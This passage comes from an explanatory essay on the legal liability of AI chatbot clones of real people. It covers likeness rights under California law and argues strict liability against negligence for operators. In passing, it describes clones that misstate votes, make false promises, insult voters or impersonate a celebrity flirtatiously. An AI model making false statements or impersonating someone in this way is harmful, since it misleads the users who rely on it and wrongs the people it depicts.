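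Unusually, the Chinese draft also restricts what a human-like chatbot says, including false promises and insults. It was aimed at emotional interaction, so it would fit an influencer's clone better than a chatbot that explains council grants.

Laws that use the words "loss of control" set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models, treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The EU's Code of Practice for model developers treats it as a systemic risk. A clone that misstates a vote or insults a voter would fall far short of both.

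### Rights over a voice and a face

People cloned without their consent need a different kind of law, because the clone wrongs them even if everything it says is true. The European Commission notes that labelling an unlawful deep fake does not make it lawful, and that deployers must also respect national laws on a person's image and voice, which differ widely. English law gives people no general right over their likeness, so a celebrity usually has to show that the public would think she had endorsed the product.

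California protects people more directly. Section 3344 of its Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without prior consent. That person can claim $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. Courts there also recognise a broader right that can cover a sound-alike. An operator therefore needs the person's permission before releasing a commercial clone, and the clone has to stay within what she permitted.

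False statements by an authorised clone do not normally infringe this right. Sexual statements might, if the contract excluded them. Meta reportedly promised such an exclusion to John Cena and the other actors whose voices it licensed. After Marjorie left Forever Voices, any claim she had under this right would have depended on whether her consent had ended with the contract.

The exceptions matter most for politicians. Section 3344 does not require consent for uses in news, public affairs or a political campaign, so Connie Chan probably had no claim under it against Scott Wiener's chatbot. California's courts also protect works that transform a likeness, so a parody is more likely to be protected than a close copy. Taylor Swift would have a stronger case against a flirtatious bot that claims to be her, but she would still have to show that its maker or Meta had used her likeness in a way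 the law covers.

### Whether liability should be stricter

Under strict liability, an operator would pay for the harm its chatbot causes even if it had been careful. This would help claimants, who otherwise have to prove carelessness when most of the evidence is on the operator's servers. CarynAI's prompt, for example, has never become public. It also seems fair for the operator to bear the cost of mistakes, because it chooses how much to test and monitor and earns the revenue, while the person who receives a false answer can do very little to prevent it.

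Critics of the Garcia ruling fear that even ordinary liability could go too far. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that Conway examined the First Amendment only cursorily. FIRE argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the protection of AI output has profound implications for free speech, because people use AI to communicate and to find information. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such lawsuits might "extinguish the AI industry", but might also fail in the end.

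That outcome seems remote for the largest companies, but small operators could easily give up. Supervising AI Mark was already too much work for Sewards. If every error had also exposed him to a claim, he would probably have limited it to a few fixed answers from the start, or never launched it. Strict liability could also reward people who deliberately coax a clone into a false promise and then ask for money, unless the law still required them to show that they had reasonably relied on the promise.

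Stricter liability might also prevent less harm than its supporters hope, because so few people discover an error that a chatbot states politely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator could prevent £10,000 of losses to voters by spending £2,000 on checking its clone's answers about grants. If only one in 20 of those losses leads to a successful claim, the operator pays £500 and saves £1,500 by not checking, whether or not the voters have to prove carelessness. A fixed minimum sum for each violation, like the one in SB 243, would give the operator more reason to check.

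The case for strict liability is strongest for statements an operator can easily check, such as how the represented person voted, what she has promised, and whether the user is talking to her or to a machine. An operator can answer these questions in approved wording, so having to pay for errors would not force it to stop the clone from discussing anything else. Negligence is probably the better standard for open conversation, where even a careful operator cannot foresee every reply, provided the operator has to keep its prompts and logs and show them to the court.
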